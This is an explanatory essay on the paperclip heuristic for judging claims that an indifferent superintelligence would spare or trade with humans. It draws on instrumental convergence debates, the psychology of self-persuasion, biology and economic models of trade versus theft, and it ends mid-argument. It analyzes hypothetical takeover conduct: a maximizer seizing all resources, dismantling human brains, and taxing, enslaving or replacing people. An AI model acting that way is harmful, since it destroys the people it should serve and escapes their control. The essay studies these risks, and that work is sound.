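# "You can't get more paperclips that way": a test for claims that a maximizer would be kind

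## What does the heuristic say, and how is it applied?

The paperclip heuristic is a rule of thumb for judging claims about how a very capable artificial agent would treat human beings. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on the risks of advanced AI, set it out in *You can't get more paperclips that way*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained ideas. The heuristic applies when someone imagines an AI whose goal has nothing to do with people, then argues that it would still trade with them, keep them alive or cooperate with them to further that goal. Yudkowsky advises asking whether some other course of action would further the goal more. If so, the AI would take that course, however useful people might have been.

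### The agent and its choice rule

The standard example of such an AI is the paperclip maximizer, or Clippy. Yudkowsky's *Paperclip maximizer* defines it as an agent that takes whichever action it believes will lead to the most paperclips. More exactly, its utility function (the score it gives to each possible outcome) is proportional to the number of paperclips times the seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. Of any two actions it has evaluated, the agent always prefers the one it expects to lead to more paperclips, but it doesn't have to be all-knowing.

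Paperclips stand for a large class of goals. In Arbital's *Convergent instrumental strategies*, an organization tries to build an AI for limited tasks, but through carelessness and an obscure error, the AI ends up valuing the contents of the patch of memory that holds its own performance score. It now wants to turn as much matter as possible into copies of that memory's "1" state, which happens to look like a tiny molecular paperclip. Little would change if the goal were diamonds instead. Some goals that sound humane belong to the same class. GreaterWrong's *Paperclip maximizer* describes an AI whose goal is to increase the number of smiles, which it could do by reconfiguring human faces or covering the galaxy with tiny smiling ones.

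The heuristic grew out of two claims about artificial minds that the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) defended. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with widely different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources. Making paperclips or diamonds takes matter and energy, and even an agent whose only goal is to keep one button pressed would build a fortress around the button and stockpile energy for repairs.

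Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* defines a convergent strategy more exactly. It divides the set Π of all policies, where a policy π is a whole course of action open to an agent, into a part X and the remainder. X is a convergent strategy if the best policy for most compactly describable goals lies inside X. "Most" here means 90%, an admittedly arbitrary threshold, of the workable utility functions that fit into a program of 20 to 1,000 bits. Yudkowsky stated what this implies for people in a list of theses that the economist Bryan Caplan answered point by point. In the version that Caplan (2016) reprints, a paperclip maximizer does not hate you, but it can make paperclips out of your atoms, so it would forgo those paperclips by leaving you alive.

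For Clippy, the whole of decision-making comes down to one line:

π* = argmax E[paperclips | π]

The formula defines π* as the available policy that would produce the most paperclips in expectation if the agent followed it. It has no term for human welfare, and the agent never chooses a second-best policy. Clippy therefore treats people well only if π* happens to treat them well.

No real agent could run through every policy, so the formula fairly describes only an agent with what Arbital calls instrumental efficiency. An agent is efficient relative to humans when no human can point to a policy that would serve its goal better. Arbital compares this to machine chess. A strong engine often protects its pawns, but it will sacrifice one as soon as that offers the best chance of checkmate, even if a spectator might think it has a drive to protect them. A person who could see the engine guarding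 pawns more than checkmate warrants would know how to play better chess than the engine, which no human does. Likewise, an efficient maximizer would treat humans well only when doing so best served its goal.

### The argument on Arbital

Surviving copies of the heuristic's page have no date or byline. A related entry, *Paperclip maximizer* by Yudkowsky and alexei (2015), was published on 17 July 2015, and its last listed revision was in March 2017. The entry on instrumental convergence describes machine learning "as of 2016". The heuristic probably dates from the same few years.

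Yudkowsky starts from the hope that if pursuing most goals leads to alarming behaviour, such as seizing resources or deceiving humans about one's intentions, it might lead to reassuring behaviour too. Arbital gives two replies. First, when you think of a kind policy π1 that is good for humans and also yields some paperclips, there will generally be a rival policy π2 that disregards humans and yields more. Second, Clippy is looking for paperclips, not for reasons to do what humans would like, so it will keep looking until it finds π2.

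The first reply would be weak without the second, since a better option doesn't affect what the agent does if the agent never discovers it. Efficiency matters here because a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than humans at practically every task) will not miss π2 if a human can describe it in a sentence. A weaker agent might well settle for π1.

### Running the test

Applied to a particular argument, the heuristic comes to four steps:

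1. Name the kind policy π1, with enough detail to say how it leads to paperclips.
2. Estimate its yield, E[paperclips | π1].
3. Name the best rival π2 you can think of, leaving human interests out of the search.
4. Compare. If π2 yields more, the maximizer does not choose π1.

A kind policy has to produce more paperclips than every alternative, so finding one better alternative is enough to rule it out.

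Most arguments for a kind maximizer stop after the second step. They show only that humans could contribute some paperclips, which is more than Clippy would get by doing nothing. Arbital illustrates the mistake with plane tickets. You want to get to San Francisco, and someone offers to take you there for $20,000. You might consider the offer if the only alternative were staying at home, but someone else sells a ticket for $400, so accepting the first offer would waste $19,600. Similarly, an argument that Clippy would keep humans around has to compare keeping them with everything else Clippy could do with the same matter, energy and time.

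The more specific a strategy is, the more likely it is that some alternative beats it. "Acquire resources" is so general that it's hard to see how any policy outside it could do better, but "acquire resources by mining them with pickaxes" almost certainly has a superior alternative. Kind policies tend to be specific in the same way, because they require Clippy to get its paperclips through one existing species, in conditions that species finds agreeable.

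The third step can use a crude plan as the alternative to the kind policy, which is to spread as far as possible, absorb all reachable matter and turn it into paperclips. Arbital supposes that an agent could make 10^55 paperclips this way, using most of the mass-energy in most of the stars it can reach before the expansion of the universe carries them out of range. Arbital does not predict that an unopposed superintelligent maximizer would follow exactly this plan. Someone watching the chess computer Deep Blue could not say which move it would make next, but could be fairly confident that it would win. Similarly, we can expect Clippy to end up with at least 10^55 paperclips without knowing how it would make them. We should therefore expect Clippy to adopt a kind policy only if that policy would be expected to produce more than 10^55 paperclips.

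This is a very high bar. An earlier wording of the entry, preserved on LessWrong, considers an agent that respects existing property rights and therefore obtains only 10^-7 of the reachable universe. By the benchmark, that share would yield about 10^48 paperclips, one ten-millionth of the number required.

Clippy would lose very few paperclips by converting every other star system and leaving Earth alone, but its choice rule rejects any plan that yields fewer expected paperclips than another. According to Arbital, an agent will use every available joule if, for each plan πi, there is another plan πj that uses one joule more and has a higher expected utility, E[U | πj] > E[U | πi]. Paperclip-making meets this condition. Converting Earth as well yields more expected paperclips than sparing it, unless sparing it saves Clippy resources it could use to make paperclips elsewhere.

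The heuristic's page gives two examples, one about trade and one about life experience. The second shows the steps clearly. The kind policy is to keep humans around and let them accumulate experience, in case some of it leads to a good suggestion about paperclips. This policy has an expected yield above zero, and the argument for it has a sound premise, because an efficient maximizer does value information that could change its choice of policy. Arbital's rival policy is to take all human brains apart, archive their contents, and simulate far more kinds of agent in far more kinds of situation than humanity could ever provide, with the simulations chosen to yield as many observations useful for making paperclips as possible. The rival provides more of what made human experience useful, since the archive keeps what people already know and the simulations add experience that is more varied than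 life on one planet and more relevant to the goal.

This comparison assumes that Clippy has the technology to read a brain without losing what matters, and to simulate agents using fewer resources than it would take to keep real ones alive. Someone might doubt both. But even if living brains remained the best source of information, Clippy could keep people in whatever numbers and conditions produced the most useful observations, and nothing guarantees that those conditions would be pleasant. A defender of the kind policy has to argue that free and flourishing humans are the most informative use of the matter and energy they take up, which is a far more specific claim than "experience is useful".

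Arbital also lists seven strategies as not plausibly convergent. The list gives no reasons, but the choice rule and Arbital's remarks elsewhere suggest one for each strategy.

| Proposed strategy | What serves the goal better |
|---|---|
| Preserve local living things in order to trade with them | Turn their matter into more efficient paperclip-making machinery |
| Explore diverse conscious experiences out of curiosity | Value each piece of information by the paperclips it leads to, and gather only what pays |
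| Let copies with other goals arise, because exact replication is too hard | Encrypt the replication instructions, which is cheap |
| Realize that other activities are more rewarding than paperclips | Keep the present goal, since a changed one would lead to fewer paperclips |
| Keep humans for the knowledge in their DNA and culture | Record the knowledge, then use the matter |
| Keep humans in case they contribute to paperclip science | Build or simulate better researchers |
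| Keep humans because the AI already has enough resources for everything else | Use the extra resources too, since more energy always means more paperclips |

The fourth row relates to a current dispute. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Clippy's case is settled by definition, because Clippy ranks every action by expected paperclips, including a change to its own goal, and such a change would normally rank low.

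### Two objections

The benchmark is a definite plan with a definite yield, so a defender of kindness knows what number to beat and could in principle beat it. A critic could fairly object to a sceptic who offered no benchmark and only answered every proposed kind policy by saying that a superintelligence would surely think of something better, because no evidence could ever count against that answer. Yudkowsky also wrote "generally", not "always". Arbital presents convergence claims as claims about defaults, and notes that in some odd situation, gathering no further resources might produce the most paperclips. It says only that anyone whose safety plan relies on being in that situation should flag this as a "load-bearing assumption".

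The complaint is still partly right. If there may be policies better than any we can think of, one of them may be better than crude conversion, and that policy could logically be kind. Arbital therefore concludes that when somebody finds a rival that beats a proposed strategy, we should give the proposed strategy a very low probability, at least until somebody finds a better version of it. It also concludes that we should not become confident that the agent will carry out the rival. The test is good for ruling out specific proposals in which Clippy is kind, but much less good for predicting what Clippy would do instead.

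The other objection is based on doubts about instrumental convergence itself. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow points out that Bostrom's thesis conflates two claims. The first is that an agent would benefit from having resources, technology and the like. The second is that the agent would be rational to pursue them. The second doesn't follow from the first, because pursuing these things takes time and other resources and carries risks. For example, a billion dollars would help Gallow with many ends, but it isn't worth the time he would need to get it.

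To examine the second claim, Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia and treats its desires as a random draw from all possible desires. An earlier draft, Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?*, defines "random" by three assumptions. Sia's expected satisfaction is the same in every possible world, our probabilities are symmetric around that average, and learning how much Sia likes some worlds tells us nothing about the others. It follows that, for any two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. With more options or several stages of choice, Gallow finds three biases: towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later.

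None of these is a general bias towards gathering resources, and the last isn't even a bias towards staying alive. Sia might be offered a choice between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette, with the same offer again if Sia survives. Other things equal, random desires will favour the roulette, because more possible plans begin with it. Gallow concludes that the convergence thesis contains grains of truth but is "mostly false".

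This weakens the heuristic less than one might expect, because Gallow's even odds come from ignorance about desires. Averaged over everything Sia might want, the cases that favour A cancel those that favour B. Clippy's goal is known, so its ranking of A and B depends on which leads to more paperclips. In one puzzle in Gallow's paper, Sia also wants only paperclips. A faultless predictor has already given Sia 100 paperclips if it predicted that Sia would hand one over at the second stage. At the first stage, Sia can give up 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction. Gallow works through the puzzle for an evidential decision theorist, an agent that chooses the act it would be gladdest to learn it had chosen. If such an agent reasons backwards from what its later self will do, it gives up the 90 and expects to finish with 9 paperclips rather than none. If it can bind itself to a plan, it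 keeps the 90, hands over the one, and expects 99. Fixing the goal therefore allows definite predictions, although evidently one also has to know how the agent plans.

Fixing the goal also answers some related worries. Gallow objects to the assumption that a superintelligence could acquire resources at little cost, because a cost is just something the agent doesn't want, and we don't know what Sia wants. For Clippy, the only cost is forgone paperclips. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that convergence arguments need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. Clippy's choice rule supplies one, on which a policy promotes the goal better when it leads to more expected paperclips. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that agents usually have several goals and won't sacrifice all the others for one. Thorstad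 would find money useful but wouldn't rob a bank, even with a guarantee of getting away with it, out of concern for other people, fairness and the rule of law. Clippy, by definition, has no other values that could restrain it in this way.

So the heuristic can be applied to Clippy without assuming the general thesis. Treating paperclips as a stand-in for other goals does require that thesis, or a good part of it. Gallow's counterexample is an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Stockpiling resources or repurposing your atoms would delay the milk. Paperclips resemble diamonds, and smiles if the agent counts them, because more matter always means more of them, but they are a poor model for a goal that the agent can finish quickly.

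Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a more favourable view of convergence than Gallow. Tarsney proves that power is a convergent goal in several precise senses, but also that many pairs of options cannot be ranked by power without some knowledge of the agent's goals. An agent that is content with most outcomes will want protection against the few bad ones, while an agent that is hard to please will want better odds of the few good ones, and these are different sorts of power. The convergence thesis is more predictive when an agent has a real chance of near-absolute power, since the ability to bring about almost any outcome suits almost any goal. Arbital's figure of 10^55 paperclips assumes such an agent, a superintelligence that is "initially unopposed". In a world of many strong parties, where a bid for power is risky, anyone running the test on Clippy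 would have to recalculate the rival option's yield to include the chance of failure.

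## Why do arguments for a kind maximizer seem convincing?

One better alternative is enough to rule out a kind policy, yet people keep proposing kind policies that have obvious better alternatives. Yudkowsky thinks they do this because they treat Clippy as someone to persuade. Arbital compares them to an employee who wants a raise and argues that it would be good for the company. The employee starts from the raise and looks for a connection to something the boss cares about. Similarly, someone who wants humanity to survive looks for a connection between human survival and paperclips, and can usually find one.

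Suppose the boss replies that the company might do better spending the money on computers. The employee immediately feels that computers are overrated and that salaries matter far more for productivity. Likewise, people who hear about a rival policy π2 tend to look for faults in it instead of comparing its yield with π1's. The employee at least finds out whether the argument worked when the boss grants or refuses the raise. Nobody has watched Clippy ignore an argument, so a bad argument can last a long time.

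### Believing one's own case

The employee in this story ends up sincerely convinced. Arbital traces this to evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers's observation that deceiving others often begins with deceiving oneself. Yudkowsky gave a fuller account in a 2008 essay, *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, on the website Read the Sequences. Our ancestors lived in tribes where political arguments could be a matter of life and death. Someone who wanted a rival executed had to persuade the others that the tribe's interest required it, and the rival had to persuade them that the tribe's moral code forbade it. People argue more persuasively for what they believe. According to Yudkowsky, we therefore evolved an instinct to believe that other people's goals require them to do what we want.

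The same essay describes another bias, which operates before anyone starts arguing. People looking for solutions mostly come up with options they would rank highly, rather than listing every option and then ranking them. A tribe facing a food shortage might think of limiting each couple to one child, but nobody would suggest having as many children as possible and eating the neighbours' daughters. A process with other goals could prefer the second plan. This bias would explain why people looking for reasons to keep humans alive overlook options that are better for Clippy, such as taking everyone apart and archiving their brains. Self-deception would explain why they keep resisting such a plan after someone else has pointed it out.

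Economists have tested the claims about persuasion in a laboratory experiment, which the blog post *persuasion and self persuasion* (2020) summarizes. Subjects took an intelligence test and then bet money on how well they had done. Those who knew they could earn money by persuading others that they had done well became more confident. The experimenters also manipulated confidence separately and found that greater confidence made people more persuasive. Both results fit Trivers's theory.

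Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, looked for the same effect outside the laboratory, at four international debating competitions. The organizers assigned each team at random to argue for or against a motion, so any difference in belief between the two sides must come from the assignment or from chance. Debaters had 15 minutes to prepare and couldn't research the topic. Surveys of 473 debaters from 58 countries covered 19 motions, one of which was that the European Union's introduction of free movement was regrettable. Debaters estimated the probability that factual statements favoring one side were true. They also estimated how likely each side was to win most of the debates in the other rooms, which measured their view of the case rather than of their own skill. Accurate answers improved their chances of a cash prize.

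At the start of the tournament, before anyone had a side to argue, the two groups held the same factual beliefs. After the 15 minutes of preparation, they differed by 7.2 percentage points on the facts and 5.9 points on the strength of the case. After an hour of hearing the other side's arguments, the gaps were about 5 and 8 points. Raising the prize from 5 to 50 euros made no statistically significant difference. More experienced debaters were less biased about the facts but no less biased about their side's chances. The economists found no clear effect on how debaters divided money between charities before the debate.

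Debaters whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side received higher scores, which again fits Trivers. But part of the bias had a simpler cause: debaters had put more effort into finding arguments for their own side, and apparently didn't allow for this when they judged the question. The same thing could easily happen with Clippy. Someone who spends an evening thinking of ways humans could be useful will end up with a long list, whether or not they have an instinct inherited from tribal politics.

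These effects are modest, at about a quarter of a standard deviation, or roughly a fifth of the average effect in laboratory studies. A bias of this size could sway someone who was undecided, but it wouldn't explain why anyone is certain that Clippy would spare us. The experiments also don't test Yudkowsky's diagnosis on beliefs about how an AI would treat people. Their subjects had a real audience and something to gain by persuading it, while people who argue about Clippy are mostly talking to each other. A direct test might ask some people what a maximizer would do with humans, and others what it would do with an equally useful alien species. If the diagnosis is right, people should find more reasons for keeping the humans than for keeping the aliens.

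### Foxes, beetles and hens

Yudkowsky's main evidence comes from the history of biology. Predators that breed freely can eat all their prey and then starve. Before 1966, some biologists, including Vero Wynne-Edwards and Warder Allee, believed that predators restrained their breeding to prevent this. The historical paper *Ronald Fisher and group selection* confirms that biologists often appealed to the "good of the group" in such explanations until the mid-1960s, when George Williams's book *Adaptation and Natural Selection* helped change opinion.

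In a 2007 essay, *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, also on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky explains what was wrong with the idea. If some foxes have fewer cubs, the rabbits they leave uneaten will feed every fox in the area, including foxes that breed without restraint and leave more offspring. A gene for restraint can spread only if the benefits go mainly to other foxes that carry it. The condition is:

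C/B < F_ST

C is what a fox loses by restraining itself, and B is what its neighbours gain, where a neighbour is any fox that benefits from the first one's restraint. F_ST describes how the population is divided. It is the average relatedness between a randomly chosen fox and a randomly chosen neighbour. If a fox's restraint meant that it raised one fewer cub and its neighbours raised four more, C/B would be 1/4, so the neighbours would have to be more closely related, on average, than half-siblings.

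Yudkowsky also cites a simulation with groups of 25 animals. Altruism reduces each altruist's fitness by 3%, purely altruistic groups are twice as fit as purely selfish ones, and newcomers from other groups replace 20% of the animals that die. Under these conditions, which favor altruism, altruists and selfish animals coexist. If the group size doubles to 50, or the fitness loss rises to 6%, selfish animals take over completely. So restraint could evolve in principle, but it was very unlikely to evolve in foxes.

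Charles Goodnight, a biologist much more favourable to group selection, partly agrees. Goodnight (2005), in *Multilevel selection*, argues that relatedness is only one way to satisfy a condition of this form. The condition depends on how much of a population's variation lies between groups, and other processes can increase that too. But Goodnight also counts Wynne-Edwards's theory of self-regulating populations among the field's "dismal failures".

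Yudkowsky thinks the biologists went wrong because they began with an attractive picture of nature in harmony and then looked for a mechanism that would produce it. But ignorance might explain the error equally well, because W. D. Hamilton didn't publish the first version of the condition until 1964, two years after the work by Wynne-Edwards that Goodnight cites.

Yudkowsky's best evidence of wishful thinking is a laboratory experiment that the biologist Michael Wade published in 1976. As Yudkowsky tells it, Wade created the extreme conditions that group selection needs, and repeatedly selected populations of flour beetles for low numbers of adults. The adults evolved to eat eggs and larvae, especially female larvae, rather than to restrain their breeding. Yudkowsky argues that anyone who calmly asked what such selection would produce would think of something like this long before they thought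 of restraint.

This account leaves out half of the experiment. According to Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*, Wade selected some groups for small size and others for large size. After nine rounds, the groups selected for small size averaged 20 beetles, and those selected for large size averaged 178. Cannibalism increased where Wade favoured small groups and decreased where he favoured large ones. Even the small populations differed in how they had become small. Some were more cannibalistic than unselected beetles, while others developed more slowly or had lower average fertility. Lower fertility is fairly close to the restraint that the early biologists expected, so "the beetles became cannibals instead" is too simple.

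The animal scientist William Muir describes a clearer counterexample in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (1996). Hens in shared cages often peck each other to death, and farmers commonly trim their beaks to prevent it. In the breeding programme Muir describes, each cage held the daughters of one father, and the breeders kept or rejected the whole family according to how the group performed. Between the second generation and the sixth, annual mortality fell from 68% to 8.8%, about the same as for unselected hens that lived alone, and the number of eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237.

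*Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* (Muir, Cheng and Croney, 2014) calls the result the "Kinder Gentler Bird". The review also reports death rates for hens with untrimmed beaks, kept 12 to a cage. Of the group-selected hens, 20% died, compared with 54% of an unselected line and 89% of a commercial line that breeders had selected for productivity in single-hen cages.

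The hens in each of Muir's cages were relatives, so his method met the condition that the foxes did not. Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, note that group selection works efficiently only when group members are sufficiently related. They also point out that in Wade's experiment, selecting individual beetles for larger populations made the next generation's populations smaller.

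The selected hens were gentler only in some situations. Craig and Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, observed less fighting among them than among unselected hens when 12 hens shared a cage. But in contests between pairs, the two kinds of hen did not differ, and the selected males were more aggressive than unselected males. The programme had made the hens peaceful in the kind of cage where the breeders measured them, but not in general.

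What selection produces depends on what the breeder or the environment favours, and on who shares the benefits. Wade's beetles therefore don't show that selection tends to produce ugly results. Generalising from them would have led us to predict the wrong outcome for Muir's hens, which stopped killing each other because the breeders selected groups that survived and laid well. Whether Clippy's goal would favour living humans in a similar way depends on whether the best plan for making paperclips includes them. The history of biology can't settle that, but it gives us a reason to distrust an answer we like before we have done the calculation.

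### A machine with no mind

Yudkowsky recommends studying evolutionary biology because biologists have had to learn not to expect human purposes from natural selection, which produces things that look purposeful. Physicists don't need training to stop them from treating electrons as people, because nothing electrons do looks like thought.

Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* offers a quicker remedy by replacing Clippy with a device that has no mind. For every output it could produce, the device looks into the future and counts the resulting paperclips, then produces the output that leads to the most. It has no intentions, and you can't persuade it that humans are productive, but you can still ask which output leads to the most paperclips.

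This picture applies only to an efficient agent, which, like a strong chess engine, has no habits that a human could see working against its goal. A weaker agent may well have such habits. For example, a chess program from 1985 might have moved its queen more often than was useful, and "it likes to move its queen" would have helped you predict its play.

The time machine metaphor overstates what Clippy could do. A time machine could find a 4096-bit encryption key at once by looking ahead to see which string of digits works, whereas a superintelligence would have to find it by some physical process and might fail. This matters when a kind policy depends on something that Clippy can't do for itself. If people held a key that Clippy needed, the time machine would output the key, but a real agent might have to bargain with them. The metaphor is useful for removing the imaginary listener, but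 we still have to estimate how many paperclips each policy would produce for an agent with limited powers.

### Motives and truth

Even if Yudkowsky is right about why people believe in a kind maximizer, the belief could still be true. He accepts this himself, noting that if the stupidest person in the world says the sun is shining, that doesn't make it dark outside. But he argues that our wishes have no reliable connection with what natural selection or a maximizer would do, so a prediction that began as a wish deserves little confidence until someone has checked it. Once someone has properly compared how many paperclips the policy and its alternatives would yield, it no longer matters why they first thought of the policy.

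The diagnosis also applies to people who expect catastrophe. Schwardmann and colleagues found that both sides in the debates persuaded themselves equally. A writer who has argued for years that a maximizer would kill everyone has a position to defend and many arguments for it, and may find it easier to think of a ruthless π2 than to notice what is wrong with one. Nobody has seen Clippy reject that writer's arguments either. Yudkowsky's account of the beetle experiment may be a small example, since it includes the beetles that became cannibals and omits the ones that became less cannibalistic.

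## Would a maximizer keep humans as trading partners?

Trade is probably the most popular of the kind policies, and it doesn't require Clippy to care about humans or humans to be better than Clippy at anything. Even a superintelligence has limited computing power, and what it uses to mine zinc for paperclips it can't use to design better factories. The value of that forgone design work is the opportunity cost of mining. Humans couldn't design the factories anyway, so they give up much less when they mine. Clippy therefore gains by paying them to mine, at any price below its own cost of mining. Clippy would also avoid a fight and get a workforce that already exists and feeds itself.

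Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* makes a similar case about radiologists. They now read chest X-rays less well than algorithms do, but they still talk to patients and judge whether an abnormality needs treatment, and their opportunity cost for that work is lower than an AI's. The economics writer Noah Smith argued in 2024 that most people might keep well-paid jobs even if AI surpassed them at every task, because the total amount of AI is limited.

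### Hotdogs and buns

These arguments rest on comparative advantage, a theory the economist David Ricardo set out in 1817. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is more productive at everything. Yudkowsky's 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* works through an example with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns.

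| | Time for 10 hotdogs | Time for 15 buns | Total without trade | Total with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours | 26 hours | 25 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours | 50 hours | 45 hours |

Without trade, Freedonia spends 18 hours on hotdogs and 8 on buns, while Sylvania spends 30 hours on hotdogs and 20 on buns. With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hotdogs, which takes 16 + 9 = 25 hours. Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs and no buns, which takes 45 hours. Freedonia then swaps 30 buns for 15 hotdogs, and both countries have what they wanted.

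The swap works because the two countries have different opportunity costs. In the time Freedonia takes to make one hotdog, it could make 2.25 buns, while Sylvania could make only 1.5 in the time it takes to make one. Both gain from trading at any rate between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hotdog, and Yudkowsky uses a rate of 2.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

Ricardo compared trade only with isolation, but a maximizer would compare it with everything else it could do, including getting rid of its trading partner. Yudkowsky points out that the arithmetic assumes everyone's labour continues to exist. It also assumes that both countries keep their land. Trade saves Freedonia one hour. But if Sylvania's farmland could support the same 50 hours of work by Freedonians, Freedonia would gain 50 hours of more productive labour by taking the land and replacing the population, minus the labour and other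 resources used in the conquest.

The difference is larger when one party is an AI. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example in which a human needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while the AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the human makes a video and trades it for two hamburgers, the human gets two hamburgers for the energy of one, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20. But if the AI took the human's 10,000 joules, it could make 500 videos. Since the AI can make a video for 20 joules, trade can't save it more than that for every 10,000 joules the human uses. As the AI gets better at making videos, it gains less from trade and more from taking the energy.

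The weaker party also has to live on what it earns. After cars arrived, horses could still do some useful work, but Yudkowsky notes that a horse's work isn't always worth the hay it needs to live. He says Native Americans' labour likewise wasn't necessarily worth more to Europeans than their land.

If humans could produce more for Clippy from a given amount of sunlight than its own machines could, Clippy would have no reason to replace them, but it might still not pay them. A commenter on *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a LessWrong post, observes that a superintelligence could probably force people to produce. The post itself argues that Ricardo's result predicts mutual gains only under certain conditions, which probably wouldn't hold between humans and a superintelligence.

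Humans might also have nothing to sell. In Yudkowsky's story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a small-town chess player loses to an International Master, then suggests they play as a team so each can make up for the other's weaknesses. The master declines because one player can simply be better than another. If the master had more games than he could handle, he might gain by handing over the easy ones. But when two people are choosing a single move, the weaker player's suggestions are very unlikely to help.

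### Krier, Lermen and the mosquitoes

These arguments came up again in late 2025, when Seb Krier, who works on frontier policy at Google DeepMind, built an online tool to illustrate comparative advantage. It divided work between groups such as 10 humans and 10 AIs. Even when the AIs were much better at everything, total output was highest if the humans did some of the work.

Simon Lermen objected that this was no reason for hope. The tool fixed the number of AIs, but developers can run as many copies of a real AI as they have chips for. The humans in the tool ended up making artisan furniture and giving each other therapy, which are no use to an AI. People also need food, space and oxygen, which their earnings might not cover.

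Krier had claimed less than Lermen's objection implied. In a reply under his own announcement, he acknowledged that comparative advantage isn't enough to ensure that humans flourish and that we would have to rely on other mechanisms for that. Lermen reported that Krier told him much the same. One commenter said Krier had been talking about artificial general intelligence, not superintelligence, but Lermen replied that the tool also had a section on superintelligence.

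Charles Dillon, in *On Comparative Advantage & AGI*, thought Lermen had argued against a position nobody held. But Dillon didn't find the theory very reassuring. Comparative advantage can be used to work out who should do which task, but not what anyone will earn. If AI workers are cheap and easy to multiply, human wages should approach zero. Europe has about 90% fewer horses than it had in 1890. A reader of Dillon's post remarked that people who disagree about this almost always disagree about what AI will be able to do rather than about economics.

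Smith had already allowed for an exception, as Mohseni (2026) notes in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*. Smith accepts that if AIs can turn energy into more computing power, starving humans to make more AI could be worthwhile. The amount of AI would no longer be fixed, and people would have to outbid AIs for cropland and the electricity that runs farm machinery. Clippy falls under this exception because it can turn land and energy into computers and paperclips.

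Lermen had also argued that Europeans didn't trade much with Native Americans and that humans don't trade with ants at all. A reader corrected the historical claim, noting that colonists bought furs, deerskins and large tracts of land, and that wampum was at times legal currency in Massachusetts. Lermen answered that the trade was small compared with the theft. Either way, years of profitable trade didn't stop settlers from taking the land.

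Another commenter answered the point about ants with the example of mosquitoes. Humans and mosquitoes would both gain if people supplied stored blood from cattle or pigs and mosquitoes stopped biting. According to the commenter, this doesn't happen because mosquitoes can't communicate or keep agreements, not because humans are stronger. Wiping them out would be very difficult and would harm the environment, so a deal would be better even for someone who didn't care about mosquitoes' welfare. Technology might eventually make extermination easy, but it might also make blood easy to supply.

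This is a good answer to the idea that the strong always destroy the weak, which is all the commenter meant to refute. It also weighs the deal against extermination, as the heuristic requires. But mosquitoes would have two advantages over humans as trading partners. They could offer to stop biting, which people would value highly, and they use very little that people want, whereas Clippy could use everything that keeps humans alive. Another commenter pointed out that a superintelligence would have to spend resources on killing us only once and would benefit almost forever.

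### Thompson's model: trade or theft

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) offers a more developed case for cooperation. Thompson's superintelligence gives no weight to human welfare. To make paperclips, it needs zinc that humans own, which it can either buy or steal. Thompson begins with humans who can punish theft, then weakens their position step by step.

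At first, a government can punish theft by fining the AI or limiting its electricity and computing power. The AI gains more from theft than from trade if nobody reacts, but less if humans punish it. They will do so only if they would lose less by punishing it than they would from the theft. If so, the AI expects punishment and trades instead.

Next, the AI is too strong to punish, but humans can move some of their zinc production to the territory of a rival AI that takes less. Suppose the AI gets S in a period when it takes everything, and only L in each period after humans have moved. If it skims just little enough to make them stay, it gets T every period. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the AI values a gain next period compared with the same gain now. In this notation, Thompson finds that the AI skims if

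δ(S − L) ≥ S − T

For example, if S is 10, T is 6 and L is 2, the AI skims when δ is at least 0.5.

In the third case, humans cannot leave. Thompson uses the economist Mancur Olson's idea of an encompassing interest, that a ruler who expects to keep collecting from the same people has a reason to keep them productive. If the AI takes everything, humans lose the incentive to produce, and the AI's income falls to L, as before. It therefore taxes them under the same condition under which it would skim. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough to meet this condition because it can keep backups of itself and has no natural lifespan.

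In the last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no future income to protect, but it can't steal zinc that doesn't exist yet. Humans can choose to produce only enough to live on, which leaves almost nothing worth stealing, and offer to make more if the AI pays in advance. The AI will pay if it is patient enough and ignore them otherwise. Thompson adapts this argument from the economist Peter Leeson's work on bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

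Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans can't impose credible sanctions, they can't escape to a rival, and the AI is short-sighted. Even if humans avoid that outcome, their situation might still be unpleasant, since the AI would tax them and give them nothing in return. Thompson also accepts that the AI might enslave people, though a patient owner would feed, educate and care for them if that increased what it could extract.

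In these cases, Thompson's AI can trade with humans, steal or skim from them, tax them or ignore them, but it can't use their land and energy for machines that would produce more zinc. That is the rival policy to consider under the heuristic. Thompson explains in a footnote that the AI would still value human output because it would have better uses for its processing power than making zinc, such as interstellar engineering. This is another argument from comparative advantage, and it also leaves out the option of replacing humans.

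Replacement is easy to add, and it reverses the effect of patience. Suppose that replacing humans costs K once and brings in M every period, while taxing them brings in T. The AI does better by replacing them if

M − T > (1 − δ)K

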